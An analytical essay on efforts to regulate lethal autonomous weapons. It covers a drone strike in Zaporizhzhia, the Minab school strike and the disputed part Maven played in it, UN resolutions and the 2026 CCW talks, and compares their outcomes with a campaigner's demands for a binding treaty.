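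In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that it was steering itself with a commercial Nvidia chip and had no link to an operator. Nolan predicted this kind of accident, but the reported fault was in navigation, and there is no sign that the drone mistook the civilians for its target. If its operators had picked out those particular tanks in advance, it was also closer to a cruise missile than to a weapon that selects its own targets. A pilot with a video link might have steered it away, or might have hit the same building.

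No reported case yet supports Nolan's more dramatic warning, in The Guardian's *Ex-Google worker calls for strict regulations to stop ‘killer robots’*, that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident.

### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) covered the US military's preliminary finding that it was responsible. As of late October, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

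There is also good evidence that US records on the site were out of date. They still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the American reporting, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

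The role of AI is disputed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir now supplies, included the school among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted the system too much. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to 凤凰网, while Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. If this account is right, the staff misunderstood what the software was checking, which is the kind of failure one would expect given Nolan's emphasis on understanding and automation bias.

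*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a different view, held by former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They say the compound was probably on a list analysts had built over decades, and that people missed the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer comparison of satellite images or an internet search could have revealed it. On that account, the strike supports more automation, at least in checking targets.

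The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a third account, from CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and people ignored them for "expediency". If they are right, staff haste was a bigger problem than trust in a computer.

In none of these accounts did software launch the missiles, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. Minab therefore supports Nolan's claim that human approval alone is a weak safeguard, but it is much weaker evidence that AI caused the deaths. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without any AI, after American planners misidentified the building and outdated databases failed to expose the mistake. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven changed the pace, cutting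 work on target lists from hours to minutes. They also said that the military's civilian-harm specialists, whose team had been cut, never assessed the school.

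## How far UN resolutions and treaty talks have met these demands

When Nolan went to Geneva with ICRAC in November 2019, 30 countries wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons and about a dozen opposed any new law, by the coalition's count. Wareham and Kantack name eight of the opponents: Australia, Britain, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. The 30 supporters included China, which wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development or production. By August 2026, 130 countries favoured a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for diplomats. The figures of 30 and 130 are not quite comparable, since a country can support binding rules without wanting the ban proposed in 2019.

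This support has had more effect in the UN General Assembly than in the CCW. A majority in the General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of Russia or the United States, but either country can block a decision in the CCW.

### Resolutions in New York

A General Assembly resolution cannot require a state to give up a weapon. According to Computer Weekly, only Security Council resolutions are binding, and most UN resolutions serve to build consensus. But the Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report, call meetings, or convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

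On 5 October 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Their appeal had no legal force, but it gave supporters of a treaty a deadline to cite.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, on 22 December 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports 152 votes in favour. Four states voted against and 11 abstained. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views but did not call for negotiations. The United States voted for it while opposing a treaty, so the vote does not show how many states would accept a ban.

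The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024, with 166 votes in favour, 3 against and 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It mandated informal consultations in New York, held on 12 and 13 May 2025 and open to every UN member, including the more than 60 that have not joined the CCW.

Resolution 79/239, adopted the same month as 79/62, concerns military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. ICRAC responded to it with a submission in April 2025. That category includes targeting software such as Maven and the Gospel, so the Assembly has separated two subjects that Nolan treats as closely connected.

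On 6 November 2025, the First Committee, which handles disarmament before the full Assembly votes, passed a third resolution on autonomous weapons. Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) quotes the resolution's concern about an arms race and "miscalculations". The resolution encouraged further exchanges but again did not call for negotiations. Another resolution had the support of 163 states in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

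Small changes in these totals mean little. The 2024 resolution passed the First Committee with 161 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, and received 166 in the full Assembly a month later.

### The draft rules in Geneva

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. It met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024, and delegations worked on it for the next two years.

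The rolling text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and its surroundings, so a ship's defensive gun might need less than a drone over a city. It also lets an army argue that its context requires very little control.

The draft was more specific about what control involves. In Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty listed the components of control, including a responsible chain of command, limits on the type of target and on the time, area and number of attacks, and a means of deactivating the weapon. Only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission. These components are close to the limits Nolan had welcomed in the House of Lords.

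The coalition accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation, but objected in its August briefing that the draft did not ban weapons that target people. It also warned that a growing focus on legal compliance could "downplay" the wider importance of human control. If control matters only as a way of obeying the law, a state could argue that a machine that reliably complies with the law needs little human control.

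The Group adopted a weaker version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that international humanitarian law applies, and includes measures on risk reduction and accountability. The following week, In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

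Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that "important paragraphs" were gone. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France said the subjects still missing included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings. The absence of those limits was a serious loss for the campaign, which wants to prohibit weapons that can change these settings without human authorisation.

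Docherty had also asked states to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Afterwards, the chair and the US delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment", which suggests that states did not agree to her request. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reported that the agreement affirms "meaningful human control", but this overstates what states accepted.

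### The Russian and American reasons

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons using AI and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted that human control is important for obeying the law but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes, which would leave a treaty with no common standard to enforce. Russia also said discussing the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive.

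In its statement, the United States said the Group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when modified systems need a new legal review. It asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It did not reject a treaty outright. By the opening of the November conference, however, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

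The American point about unfinished work has some merit. France, which was open to negotiations, also said experts still had to settle the legal review of modified weapons. But states can work out such details while they negotiate, and the Group had already spent three years on the text. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

### The Seventh Review Conference

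The UN and the Red Cross renewed their appeal in August 2026, saying that the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The conference opened on 16 November with a procedural dispute, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak.

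By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's report.

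The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty. By Thursday evening the proposal's main provisions were in square brackets, which meant states had not agreed on them. On Friday the text became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters then dropped the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

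At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and delegates said its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both phrases had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with work continuing to 2028.

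Whether that instrument will be binding depends on a recommendation from the Group, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The Group works by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can block the recommendation.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, still called the result "a significant step forward" in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The new mandate goes slightly further than the last one, because states must now draft the instrument itself rather than list its possible elements. But it misses the 2026 deadline and leaves the biggest question open for up to two more years.

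### Nolan's demands and the agreed texts

Nolan wants a binding treaty, and none exists. The Assembly's resolutions and the September report are not binding, and the November mandate could still produce a non-binding document.

States have come closer to agreeing that they should prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. France said the September report confirms this division. But In den Bosch described the report's prohibitions as part of affirming existing humanitarian law, so they seem to add little to what is already illegal. The report also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. This addresses Nolan's worry about complex software, but only as a way to reduce risk, not as the ban the coalition wants. The conference's final wording on the new instrument does not mention prohibitions.

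The proposed ban on weapons that target people has made the least progress. According to the coalition's briefing, the Group was not even discussing it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, supports such a ban. Docherty was willing to leave the ban for later negotiations, a sensible tactic while a mandate seemed achievable. But those negotiations have not begun, and nothing in the agreed texts would stop an attack like the one near Bakhmut if the weapon otherwise complied with the law.

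The agreed language comes closest to Nolan's demands on human control, but it covers only lethal autonomous weapons in armed conflict. The general obligation she wants would also cover police robots and software that recommends targets. Even for autonomous weapons, the report does not guarantee the time to deliberate that her argument requires.

### Routes around the veto

Supporters can start negotiations within the convention without unanimity. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General must call a conference if a majority of the members, 65 of 128, agree. The coalition says that 66 members had backed the rolling text as a basis for negotiations before the Group weakened it, so a majority may be possible. But backing a text is easier than joining a challenge to Russia and the United States. Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts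 protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore claim a veto over the final protocol.

States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. After the CCW produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they completed the Mine Ban Treaty the next year. In November 2006 a CCW review conference refused to open negotiations on cluster munitions. Norway then started a separate process, and states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Neither process gave opponents a veto. A General Assembly vote could open similar talks on autonomous weapons, with the advantage that every UN member would be invited.

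The main objection, which Bergstrom made in 2019, is that a treaty without the major military powers would achieve little. India and South Korea both told the September meeting that the CCW is valuable because it brings those powers together with other states. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, so even supporters of a treaty might not follow Austria or Ireland if they took the talks outside the CCW.

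The cluster munitions treaty has had mixed results. Although the United States never joined, the last US manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the weapons in 2016, partly because orders had fallen. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to make effective, because Russia and Ukraine are already using such weapons and armies can build them with commercial parts.

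A treaty among willing states is nonetheless more likely to meet Nolan's demands than one negotiated in the CCW. Russia and the United States have both resisted binding rules, and a CCW text they would accept would probably not ban targeting people. A separate treaty could, but at first it would bind few of the armies most likely to break it. Stop Killer Robots has said that the forum matters less than starting negotiations.

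### Nolan's personal influence

The evidence shows that Nolan took part in the campaign, but not that she changed any government's policy. She was one of three ICRAC delegates in Geneva in November 2019, in a campaign delegation of more than two dozen people. Wareham and Kantack also show that 26 of the 30 countries calling for a ban had taken that position by April 2018, when she still worked at Google.

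In November 2019, when Nolan led the campaign's work in Ireland, the Irish government supported only a non-binding political declaration. Seven years later, it was among the governments pushing hardest for a binding treaty. Her work may have helped, but many other states moved the same way, and no known statement by the Irish government credits her.

The Assembly's 2025 warning about "miscalculations" also resembles Nolan's 2019 warning about accidental wars. But other writers on military technology had warned of accidental escalation before she did, and diplomats had many sources for the idea.

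Nolan gave evidence to the House of Lords committee in 2023. In a September 2026 statement, Britain welcomed a new mandate within the CCW but did not call for a binding treaty.
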